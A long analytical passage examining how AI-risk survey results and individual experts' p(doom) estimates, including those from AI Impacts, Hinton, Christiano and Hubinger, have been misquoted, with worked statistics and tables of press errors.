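The New York Times essay mistakenly combined the number of people who took the whole survey, the "half" from one question, and a description of the danger that fits another. The mistake is understandable, because AI Impacts' page doesn't state how many people answered each question.

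Of Best's four kinds of error, only compound error is missing from this chain, since nobody used the half in a further calculation. The numbers were distorted far less than the anorexia figure, which came out some 2,000 times too high. The half and the ten percent stayed the same almost everywhere, but the words around them changed.

### How exact the half is

A random group of 162 people will usually differ a little from the larger group it comes from. The usual 95 percent margin for a share p among n people is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). For 81 people out of 162 this gives

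1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points either way, so anything from 42 to 58 percent would be compatible with the result. For the 48 percent of 559 people who answered the extremely-bad-outcome question it gives

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points either way, from 44 to 52 percent.

By this standard "half" and "nearly half" are the same finding, so it matters little that the true figure was 48 percent. The "over 700" in the New York Times essay matters more. A figure of one half based on 738 answers would have a margin of error of less than 4 points, so the essay made the result look about twice as precise as it was.

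These margins account only for random sampling error. The selection was partly random, since AI Impacts divided the authors from the two conferences at random between its own survey and one that other researchers were running. But the formula doesn't account for the wording of the questions or for non-response bias, which could put the true share far outside either margin.

### The plane with the worried engineers

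Harris then asked whether you would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it said there was a ten percent chance that "everybody goes down". The New York Times essay opens with the same comparison, and Raskin used it on NBC, where Holt answered, "Leave me at the gate!" The survey's respondents had said ten percent or more, so the talk and the essay slightly understated the figure by giving a flat ten percent, and the summary of Beck's programme overstated it by giving "more than" ten percent.

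The comparison works because most people know how to respond to a plane that might crash but not to a subjective probability. It also makes the exact figure almost irrelevant. Nobody would board at 5 percent or 1 percent either, so the audience would give the same answer with the median from any of the three questions. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how closely the engineers, the plane and the passengers resemble what they stand for.

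The survey's respondents had never built or tested the machines they were asked about, so their ten percent rests on much less evidence than an aircraft engineer's estimate would. That isn't obviously reassuring, because few people would be more willing to board a plane if its engineers admitted they had no data on whether it would stay up.

Sundin objected to the plane analogy because nobody in 2023 knew how to build a superintelligent AI, so there was neither a plane nor a blueprint for one. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the risks of a jumbo jet. This is a good objection to the essay's claim that the companies building "today's large language models" were already racing to put humanity on that plane, because the respondents had given their ten percent for future systems, not for GPT-4. But Harris and Raskin told their audience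 that they wanted people to act before AI "becomes entangled in our society", as they think social media did. If they are right, it will be too late to refuse once the plane is finished, so the engineers need to be asked about the risks while they are still designing it.

The passengers are the least realistic part of the plane analogy. A nervous traveller can stay at the gate, and only those on board are in danger, but nobody can opt out of an AI that destroys humanity. The real situation is worse in this respect, a point the essay makes by putting "all of humanity" on the plane. On the other hand, the traveller gives up very little by staying home, while the survey's respondents expected a great deal from AI. On average, they gave an extremely good outcome a 24 percent chance and an extremely bad one 14 percent. Sundin counted 110 respondents who thought an extremely good outcome at least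 as likely as not, and 50 who thought this of an extremely bad one. A closer match would be a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation that may cure her, and some patients sensibly accept a ten percent risk of dying.

Harari and his co-authors answered that no amount of benefit matters "if the foundation collapses". They wanted companies to go at a speed that "enables us to get this right", not to stop altogether, just as a passenger who hears that the engineers are worried would want them to fix the plane before it takes off. So the comparison is a better argument for delay than for a ban, and it works only if the delay would make the plane safer.

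Tegmark used an asteroid instead. In his analogy, half of all astronomers give it at least a ten percent chance of wiping out humanity, and people respond with denial and jokes. This avoids the reply that aviation became safe through trial and error, including many crashes, because nobody could learn from an asteroid that kills everyone. The analogy also leaves out the benefits of AI, since an asteroid has none, although Tegmark does address the argument that superintelligence would be valuable. The analogy's weakness is that astronomers can calculate an orbit from observations and refine the odds each night, while AI researchers have no such method.

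In September 2026, the Axios article on the row over Coxon and Hubinger used the plane comparison again, this time with a Boeing. The imagined head of safety also admits that the company "still doesn't know how to make it safe". This version fixes some of the older problems. The company has yet to build the aircraft, as Sundin said should be the case, and the speaker works on safety, as Hubinger does at Anthropic, whereas the 2022 respondents were mostly ordinary researchers. Sundin's comparison with the Wright brothers is also less apt now, given the "breathtaking leaps" in AI systems' autonomy and hacking abilities that Axios describes over the previous year. But the new version replaces half of the engineers with one head of safety, so readers don't learn how many of the other engineers agree.

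## Fact-checks and press reports that introduced new errors

By the spring of 2023 the claim about half of AI researchers had spread so widely that journalists and scientists began to check it. They found real faults, but some also published errors of their own, most of which made the survey look weaker than it was. When AI Impacts released the survey's next edition in January 2024, reporters made different errors, which mostly made researchers seem less worried than they were.

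### Four checks of one claim

Steven Levy of Wired heard Harris and Raskin give their talk in New York and wrote about it in *How to Start an AI Panic* (March 2023). The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), itself a fierce attack on the two campaigners, calls Levy's article scathing. But Levy also checked the statistic about researchers and found it roughly accurate. Unlike most of the other critics, he judged the tone of the talk separately from the accuracy of its number.

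Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published a fact-check of the claim and was "not convinced" by the survey. That is a careful verdict, because weak evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Sundin, who recommended her article to his readers, went further and began his title with "No", although he argued mostly that the survey was too small and too unrepresentative to support the conclusions people drew from it. If so, it can't show that researchers reject the claim either.

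Sundin's article appeared on 9 May 2023, and Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, called it "worth reading" the next day. Sundin rightly noted that the survey had asked two very similar questions, and that the campaigners had picked the one with a median twice as high. He also pointed out that the New York Times essay, which cited "over 700 top academics", was wrong about both the number of people behind the figure and their standing.

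But he misstated the claim while refuting it. One of his headings gives it as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which leaves out the ten percent chance. Harris and Tegmark, whom he quotes, had both included it, so on this point his heading is less accurate than their statements.

He also left out the result that hurt his case most. To show that researchers were more hopeful than fearful, he used the extremely-bad-outcome question, which had 559 answers, and counted the people who gave an outcome a probability of 50 percent or more. By that measure, 20 percent expected an extremely good outcome and 9 percent an extremely bad one. He didn't report that 48 percent gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 10 percent or more. That is nearly the half he was disputing, and it came from a question with more than three times as many answers as the one behind the disputed claim.

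Sundin then offered some joke headlines, such as "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!", and said that nobody should draw such conclusions from the survey. The 50 is presumably the sum of the mean answers for "extremely good" (24 percent) and "on balance good" (26 percent), but an outcome that is good on balance is far from paradise. His joke shows that the same answers could have produced a cheerful slogan, though this takes a larger distortion than the one he was mocking.

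The oddest part is his closing advice that Harris, Tegmark and Harari should write with the help of AI, which could have warned them that their claim was untrue. As an example, he says an AI warned him that it could not find a research report he had cited. His footnote explains that the report was from 2022 and ChatGPT's data ended in 2021. AI Impacts published its survey in August 2022, so ChatGPT would probably have failed to find that too, and the campaigners would have got the same warning whether or not they had quoted it correctly.

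The Daily Beast had a good point about Harris's inconsistency. After the talk, the journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that his figure came from a single question, with around 150 responses, in a survey that had not been peer reviewed. Harris answered, "Don't trust one survey." Within weeks he co-wrote a New York Times essay that opened with the plane comparison, which rests on that one survey.

The rest of The Daily Beast's treatment is careless. It reports that "only 3 percent of 4,271 AI experts" whom AI Impacts contacted, and 20 percent of those who took the survey, answered the question. Those percentages fit 149 answers (3.5 percent and 20.2 percent) better than 162 (3.8 percent and 22.0 percent). They therefore seem to describe the general wording, which had a median answer of 5 percent, whereas the slogan comes from the control wording. The article says the talk took place a month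 after an open letter of March 2023, but also says Levy reviewed it in March. It cites Levy in support of its criticism without mentioning that he found the figure roughly right.

### What "4 percent" measures

Sundin's main argument was that the question behind the slogan had a response rate of 4 percent. He got this by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had invited, and the division is correct. But it combines two quantities:

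162 ÷ 4,271 = (738 ÷ 4,271) × (162 ÷ 738)

3.8% ≈ 17.3% × 22.0%

The real response rate, the share of invited people who took the survey, is 17.3 percent. The 22.0 percent mostly reflects the random allocation of questions, since nearly everyone else among the 738 was not shown the control wording.

A computer assigned respondents their questions, but Sundin wrote as if they had chosen which ones to answer. He separately calculated that 22 percent had answered the question and called this "still low", as if the other 78 percent had seen it and skipped it. He also wondered what it meant that people had chosen to answer questions that dealt only with dangers.

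A fair response rate for a single question is the 17.3 percent multiplied by the share of people who answered the question after seeing it. For 2023, AI Impacts gives 90 percent as the lowest such share and 96 percent as the average. If the share for the control wording was in that range, its response rate was between 15.6 and 16.6 percent, about four times Sundin's figure.

The 2023 edition shows why his method can't be right. His method gives the general wording a response rate of 3.5 percent in 2022 (149 of 4,271) and 6.6 percent in 2023 (1,321 of about 20,000), but the survey's real response rate fell from 17 to 15 percent. His figure rose only because AI Impacts showed the general wording to about half of its respondents in 2023 and apparently to about a fifth in 2022.

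Sundin's figure counts people who were never asked as if they had declined to answer. This matters because refusals can bias a result, whereas random allocation only makes it less precise.

The actual response rate of 17 percent was enough to support the criticism that most of the profession had not been heard from. Half of those who responded gave ten percent or more, so the share of all 4,271 authors who would have done so could in principle be anywhere from about 9 percent (if every nonrespondent would have answered below ten) to about 91 percent (if none would have). If the response rate had really been 4 percent, the range would be 2 to 98 percent. Neither extreme is likely, and Grace's checks on later data suggest that the true share is much nearer the middle.

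Sundin's mistake was partly excusable, since Grace now admits that AI Impacts' description of the 2022 survey was "terse" and may have caused some of the misunderstandings. Her full explanation of the random allocation came out on 31 October 2025, according to AI Impacts' blog, almost two and a half years after his article. Until then, readers who came across the "4 percent" had to work out the mistake themselves. By then it could also be confused with the actual 4 percent response rate of the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

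### Five percent of what?

In the 2023 edition, 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and the median answer to most of the questions was 5 percent. Many journalists chose the 5 percent figure, which is shorter and sounds like a fact about the world rather than a summary of respondents' estimates.

AI Impacts' own press release made the distinction easy to miss by putting "human extinction" in the headline and mentioning the wider event, extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, only in the text. Grace's view of how much the difference matters seems to have changed. In a March 2023 AI Impacts post about the 2022 answers, she guessed that a lot of the probability respondents had put on "extremely bad" outcomes pointed at "human extinction levels of disaster". By October 2025 she saw some evidence that literal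 extinction made up only a small part of it. Both statements can be true if the disasters she meant in 2023 include permanent disempowerment.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by reporting a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This halved the median for loss of control, which was 10 percent. The 5 percent came from the question wordings that didn't mention control. The year before, Harari and his co-authors had made the opposite error by attaching the 10 percent from the control wording to AI in general, which doubled the median.

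Gizmodo understated the results twice more. It reported that roughly half of the optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, gave extinction a "non-zero" probability. But 48 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent, and others gave them 1 or 2 percent. A caption said that "some researchers" saw at least a ten percent chance of extinction through loss of control, but just over half of those asked gave extinction or disempowerment at least that probability.

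IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* calls the 5 percent a "mean". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the general wording, so the figure IFLScience gave was less than a third of the actual mean. Unlike IT Brew's "average", "mean" can't be defended as a loose use of the word.

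A quotation in the same IFLScience article points to an error in the original paper. According to the quotation, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, estimated "a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or disempowerment. That can't be true of the 51.4 percent, which comes from the control wording, where the median answer was 10. If more than half of those respondents had answered above 10, the median would have been above 10 too, so the figure must include people who answered exactly 10.

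VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* repeated the researchers' own phrase, "greater than 10%", for "roughly half of all respondents". Since many people answer exactly 10%, the share who gave more than 10% is probably well below half.

The news site Decrypt misreported the survey most severely, writing that only around 5 percent of researchers saw a high chance of catastrophe. The 5 percent was the median probability researchers gave, not the share of researchers who held that view.

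When the median answer is 5 percent, the share of people who see a high chance of disaster could be anything from zero to just under half. If 101 researchers answer and all of them say 5 percent, the median is 5 and nobody sees a high chance. If 50 of them say 1 percent, one says 5 and 50 say 90, the median is still 5, but almost half the group thinks disaster very likely. The survey therefore had to count that share separately.

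They did count it, and at a threshold of ten percent the share was 38 to 51 percent. VentureBeat quotes them as reporting that one in ten put at least a 25 percent chance on outcomes "in the range of human extinction". Decrypt didn't define "high", so its sentence may happen to be accurate at some threshold above 25 percent.

AI Impacts had warned against this misreading on 8 March 2023, one day before Harris and Raskin's talk in San Francisco, but on a page that the people who needed the warning had no particular reason to visit. Grace called the misreading "much less alarming" than the real result.

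| Who | What they reported | What the 2023 respondents answered | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, press release | "Human extinction", in the headline | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Event too severe |
| Gizmodo | 5% chance that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity | Median of 10% for loss of control, with disempowerment included | Probability too low, event too severe |
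| IFLScience | Mean of 5% | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% | Too low |
| VentureBeat | About half gave more than 10% | Between 41% and 51% gave 10% or more | Too high |
| Decrypt | Around 5% of researchers saw a high chance | 38% to 51% gave 10% or more | Too few worried researchers |

Critical coverage of the survey was sometimes at least as accurate as favorable coverage. Scientific American reported the median correctly. Its most specific complaint came from the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who said the scenarios put to respondents were vague about what the AI could do and when. The criticism about timing is fair for every question except the one with a 100-year limit. The criticism about capabilities is fair for the three extinction-or-disempowerment questions, which refer only to future AI, but not for the extremely-bad-outcome question, which assumes high-level machine intelligence.

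### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

An organisation can also misreport its own survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked more than 300 experts for predictions since June 2025. The institute's report on the first results stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, in which AI writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

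The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the preceding years, not how likely rapid progress was. A candidate predicted to get 55 percent of the vote might similarly have a 90 percent chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another forum member, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the problem in November 2025.

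Take an expert who really does think rapid progress 23 percent likely. She expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20 percent to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The panel scores forecasts by their squared error, and under that rule her best answer is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely they are:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent

If the panel scored forecasts by the size of the error instead, she should answer 20 percent, because that is the result she expects in the more likely case. So the same belief of 23 percent can lead to a forecast of 36 or 20 percent, depending on the scoring rule. In titotal's own example, which has a panel of 57, "rapid" gets 49 votes in one case and 13 in the other. The best answers should then be 21 and 13 votes, but titotal gives 20 and 11. This small error doesn't affect the argument.

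A footnote in the report had made the confusion worse by describing the question as one about the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". That probability differs from both the share of votes and the chance of rapid progress.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the text in three places. The report now reads that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers explained that they asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes, which lets the institute find out which experts forecast well. Ezra Karger added that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood,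 but still thought that the institute should have asked people directly what they believed and used additional questions for the scoring.

Even with the wording corrected, the 23 percent figure is hard to interpret. The full question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one panellist, an experienced forecaster, admitted that he had answered the wrong question. Others probably did the same. The figure may therefore mix predictions of how people would vote with panellists' own probability estimates, and nobody can now separate the two.

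The figure is about the speed of progress, but it could easily end up in somebody's p(doom). In 2026 the same institute published estimates of the probability of catastrophe, with medians of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress. Combining these into one figure requires the probability of each scenario, and the old sentence seemed to supply one. Using it that way would be a compound error in Best's sense, which the corrected sentence makes harder to commit.

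### The slogan and the 2024 answers

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave the slogan its best support so far. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents, across the three wordings, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at ten percent or more. This may seem to show that Harris, Tegmark and the others were right, or at least early.

In April 2023, Tegmark wrote that a recent survey "showed" that half of AI researchers saw at least a ten percent chance of extinction. This was a mistake about the 2022 survey, and answers collected two years later can't change what that survey found. Someone who says today that half of AI researchers see at least a ten percent chance is making a new claim that needs its own evidence, and can cite the 2024 answers for it.

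The new data helped the New York Times essay's version of the statistic most. That version had seemed one of the worst because it described the general wording of the question, for which "half" was false in 2022. In 2024 the median answer to that wording was 10 percent, so at least half of those who saw it answered 10 percent or more, and the essay's sentence now describes the answers correctly. Its description of the respondents has become less accurate. The essay placed them "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts itself thinks those companies' researchers are now probably under-represented.

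Tegmark's version still misstates the event. The new figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and 51 percent is only about 759 of the 1,489 people who answered. If about 15 of them had put part of their ten percent on a world where humans survive without power, the share who see a ten percent risk of extinction alone would fall below half. It would be surprising if so few had. Sundin's title, which denies that half of researchers see a ten percent risk that AI "will kill us", may therefore be correct, though his article hardly uses this argument.

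"AI researchers" also needs a qualification, because the respondents were the 10 percent of AI Impacts' invitees who replied. Portfolio told its readers that they do not represent the whole AI industry. Yet the teaser for the same article says that half of AI researchers estimate the chance of human extinction "or loss of power" at ten percent or more. This is better than the 2023 slogan because it mentions loss of power as well as extinction. But it again presents the respondents as the whole profession, and it omits the condition that the loss of power be "permanent and severe".

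The 2024 answers also support summaries other than "half". Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. A campaigner can truthfully say that a quarter of the researchers who replied see at least a one-in-four chance of disaster, and an AI company can truthfully say that a quarter put it at 1 percent or less. Hanania's conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" goes too far, since 72 percent of respondents to the same edition of the survey wanted more research on AI safety.

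Comparing these quarters with older press reports would be another mistake, because the questions may differ. VentureBeat reported that one in ten respondents gave at least 25 percent in 2023, and the comparable share appears to be 26 percent by the end of 2024. But the 26 percent combines the three extinction-or-disempowerment wordings, and VentureBeat doesn't identify the question behind its figure. If it was the extremely-bad-outcome question, which tends to get lower answers, much of the apparent rise comes from comparing different questions.

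The slogan also describes the present using answers from December 2024. Alliancy reports a figure of "more than four in ten" from the more recent Cybernews poll of October 2026, but this does not establish a fall from 51 percent. "Catastrophe" is a broader event, the poll set a deadline, and a sample of 103 people is too small to distinguish four in ten from half.

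## Personal estimates and what is lost when they are quoted

Anyone who doubts a survey figure can look up the question and recount the answers. A personal estimate usually comes from a single sentence in an interview or social media post, so whoever quotes it decides how much of its meaning to keep. Often the speaker had not decided which event the estimate covered or by what date.

### Where a personal figure comes from

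In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles quoted only those last two words, so a forum member posted the whole exchange as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023). On its own, the phrase sounds like an understatement from someone with a figure in mind, but in context it is closer to a refusal to give one.

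Other people break the question into steps. In 2023 one online commenter put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent or more if governments and companies do nothing effective about AI, and then asked how likely they are to do something effective. The commenter didn't want to commit to a figure, so suppose the chance of effective action is 60 percent. Then p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 percent. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore be nearly 30 points apart because one of them thinks governments and companies are more likely to act effectively.

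How someone divides up the question can also raise or lower their estimate. If disaster requires six things to go wrong, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, its probability is 26 percent (0.8⁶). If disaster can happen in any of five independent ways, each 10 percent likely, its probability is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A list of likely steps can therefore give a lower figure than a list of unlikely routes. Someone who thinks of a seventh step or a sixth route gets a new figure without having learned anything about AI.

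One forum writer, who admitted to getting a p(doom) "mostly through vibes", tried to improve on it by giving a probability to each of eleven sceptical claims that the podcast Doom Debates had collected. The writer gave 15 percent to the first, that human-level AI isn't coming soon. The last, "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", could be true whatever the risk is, so it is unclear how its probability should affect the overall estimate.

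A single figure also doesn't show which assumption makes it high or low. Somebody online asked the AI researcher Joshua Achiam why he apparently put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The questioner suggested that Achiam might think nobody would build human-level AI by then, that it would not be capable enough to take over, or that a takeover would leave some people alive. Someone who gives the first reason may expect far more danger after 2032, while someone who gives the last may think it quite likely that machines will end up ruling the survivors.

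In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. His best-known figure, "sort of 10 to 20%", was the one he considered plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Adjusting your estimate towards other people's is sensible when they may know something you don't, but it makes the estimate hard to use. Suppose three colleagues privately put the risk at 2, 10 and 60 percent, for a mean of 24. If each moves halfway towards that mean before speaking to a reporter, they will say 13, 17 and 42. The mean is still 24, but the gap between the most and the least worried has shrunk from 58 points to 29, so readers will think the three agree much more than they do. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent also already reflects his colleagues' views, so listing it beside their estimates counts those views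 twice.

Hinton gave both figures in the same answer, but people have quoted each without the other. The expert comments page on the If Anyone Builds It website has only the "more than 50 percent", and most news reports have only the 10 to 20 percent. JLW Newsletter (2026) has both, but presents them as a telling "shift from 50% to 15%", with Hinton growing calmer as public awareness of the danger grew.

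### Five numbers from one person

Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2023 he told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that left many or even most people dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted him correctly, but its headline gave only the top of his range and described the takeover as an apocalypse.

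The same year, Christiano published separate estimates for several bad outcomes. He said he did this largely because some people had misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. In his table, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | A headline it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | "One-in-nine chance that AI kills most of us" |
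| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | "15% chance of AI takeover" |
| Most humans die for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | "One-in-five chance that most humans die" |
| AI takes over, whether humans built it or earlier AI did | 22% | "22% chance that machines seize control" |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | "Almost even odds that AI era ruins humanity" |

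Any of these figures could appear in print as his p(doom), and the largest is more than four times the smallest. A campaigner could honestly quote 46%, and a lobbyist for the AI industry 11%.

The figures overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes twice. The 46 percent includes the 22 percent for takeover and 9 percent for most people dying without a takeover (20 − 11), which leaves 15 percent for futures that go wrong in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. Subtracting 11 from 22 also suggests that most people survive in about half of his takeover scenarios. A reader objected that the 11 percent has a ten-year limit and the 22 percent doesn't. Christiano replied that he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

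None of the five figures is the probability of human extinction, and by "most humans" he meant more than half. The figures also aren't tied to a calendar date, because the ten years start whenever somebody builds powerful AI, which might be 2030 or 2060.

Christiano's estimates take into account that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. When a commenter raised the case of nobody trying to avoid a takeover, he put the risk from AI that humans build at about 50 percent instead of 15, and at perhaps 80 to 90 percent if the neglect went on indefinitely. He added that it isn't very clear what "no effort" would mean. Quoting him as putting AI takeover at 50 percent would therefore repeat a figure he gave but omit its condition.

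He also warned that his numbers were imprecise. He might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without new evidence, and he asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Only the 15 percent had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. A newspaper that printed "22 percent" would imply far more precision than he claimed.

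In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano described the risk in words, without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a stronger statement reported by Axios, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, though he says only that most people "could" die as a result. The clearest change is the mention of the very near term, because his earlier figures had no date. His estimate may well have risen since 2023, but "meaningful risk" would also describe a 15 percent chance.

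### What the famous figures refer to

Fortune describes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance of a takeover, while Snoswell and colleagues describe it as the chance of extinction. According to ZME Science, he also gave this figure on BBC Radio 4 when an interviewer asked about a potential AI apocalypse.

On 9 September 2026 he discussed a different number, the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's Newsnight, asked whether he believed it was more than 10 percent. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he said nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to say 1 percent. Derbyshire then repeated his answer without mentioning the decade, and he said "Yes".

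So Hinton was commenting on someone else's estimate, and the sentence he confirmed had no deadline. Reporters restored the ten-year deadline, probably rightly, because the original question included it and he went on to say that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. These timelines come from 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Business Insider story. The same summary attributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent to Coxon, who had not given a percentage.

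Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could cover extinction, a dictatorship or an economic collapse, and it doesn't follow that he thinks the other 75 percent will go well. Axios's explainer on p(doom) credits him with a 10 to 25 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome". That range has circulated since 2023, so he may have settled on the top of it or just been speaking loosely. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) attaches the same range to "civilizational catastrophe".

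The same two Axios articles report Elon Musk's figure differently. In one, he puts the risk "as high as 20%", and in the other, "around 20%". The first wording makes 20% the upper limit of his estimate, while the second makes it his best guess.

Rankings often put Yann LeCun at or near zero. In the statement Axios quotes, he gives no number, calls any guess a wild one, and says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To turn that into a percentage, a list-maker would need to know how likely LeCun thinks a nuclear holocaust is, and how much less he means by "a lot less".

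| Whose figure | Event | By when | On what condition | What kind of number | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024: over 50% | An "existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated | His own view | JLW Newsletter treats it as an old estimate that he later lowered |
| Hinton, since 2024: 10–20% | Varies; AI takeover in the Fortune quotation | Usually not stated | Unclear | His view adjusted towards others' | Snoswell and colleagues have extinction within three decades |
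| Hinton, September 2026: 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade, in the question | None | A comment on Hubinger's estimate | 凤凰网 credits the estimate to Coxon |
| Amodei, 2025: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | A single guess | Often replaced by his older range of 10–25% |
| Musk: up to 20% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The top of a range | Becomes "around 20%" |
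| Hubinger, September 2026: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None, though his worry is about future superintelligence | A minimum | Los Angeles Times summary has "this decade" and several researchers |
| LeCun: no figure | Doom | Not stated | None | A comparison with nuclear war | Other lists give him a number close to zero |

Hubinger's statement is the most complete in the table. It includes a person, an event and a deadline, and he made clear that the number was his own. Its main gap is the lack of an upper limit, since "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 60.

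### Putting the figures on the same footing

A risk spread over ten years is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly rate. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years means

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 percent a year. Going the other way, 1 percent a year for ten years comes to 9.6 percent and not 10, because humanity can't go extinct in year seven if it already did so in year three.

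Most of Hubinger's 10 percent almost certainly falls in the later years of the decade, because he thinks present models pose little danger and fears what superintelligence might do. If all of it fell in the second half, the yearly risk would be zero for five years and then about 2 percent. The 1 percent is a yearly average, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his estimate for 2027.

The conversion is most useful for comparing figures with different deadlines. Snoswell and colleagues attribute to Hinton an estimate of 10 to 20 percent over three decades, which is about 3.5 to 7 percent over one decade at a constant rate. His "not unreasonable" 10 percent within a decade is therefore higher than even the upper end of the older estimate. A reader who saw "10 to 20 percent" one year and "10 percent" the next would probably think he had become less worried.

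Confusing "the next decade" with "this decade" makes the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's claim about two and a half times as high. At a steady rate, a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or about 4 percent over the four years or so that were left of this decade. Fitting the whole 10 percent into those four years means a yearly risk of about 2.6 percent.

Multiplying a conditional figure by the probability of its condition gives the overall risk, so a 20 percent risk given superintelligence and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence make 10 percent. Dividing an overall figure by the probability of the condition gives the conditional risk. If nearly all of the risk in Hubinger's estimate comes from superintelligence, and he thinks there is an even chance of it arriving within ten years, he must put the danger at more than 20 percent if it does arrive. If he thinks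 the chance of its arriving is only one in four, the danger must be over 40 percent. He hasn't said which, so a colleague could accept his 10 percent while disagreeing with him about both the chance of superintelligence and the danger if it arrives.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional in the same way. A person could believe the title and still have a low p(doom) if they were confident that nobody would build superintelligence.

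### Lists that rank people

Writers who collect p(doom) figures usually list them from lowest to highest. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post, has a typical list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is at 2 percent, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3, Christiano at 10 to 20, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35 and Yudkowsky above 90. The list also includes the median respondent to Grace's survey, at "5 - 10%", and the average person working on AI alignment, at about 30 percent. Holden Karnofsky, known for his work in philanthropy, is at 50 percent "on a somewhat related question".

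The blog's author noted that his list gives the false impression that everyone but Yudkowsky is at 50 percent or below, because he could include only well-known people who had publicly given a number. This requirement would also exclude anyone who thinks such numbers are meaningless. He put his own estimate at 33 percent and said that he goes back and forth on it more than he can justify.

A person's place in such a ranking can depend on which of their figures the compiler happened to find. Christiano is fourth from the bottom at 10 to 20 percent. His 46 percent estimate for a ruined future would put him sixth from the bottom of the eight, just below Karnofsky.

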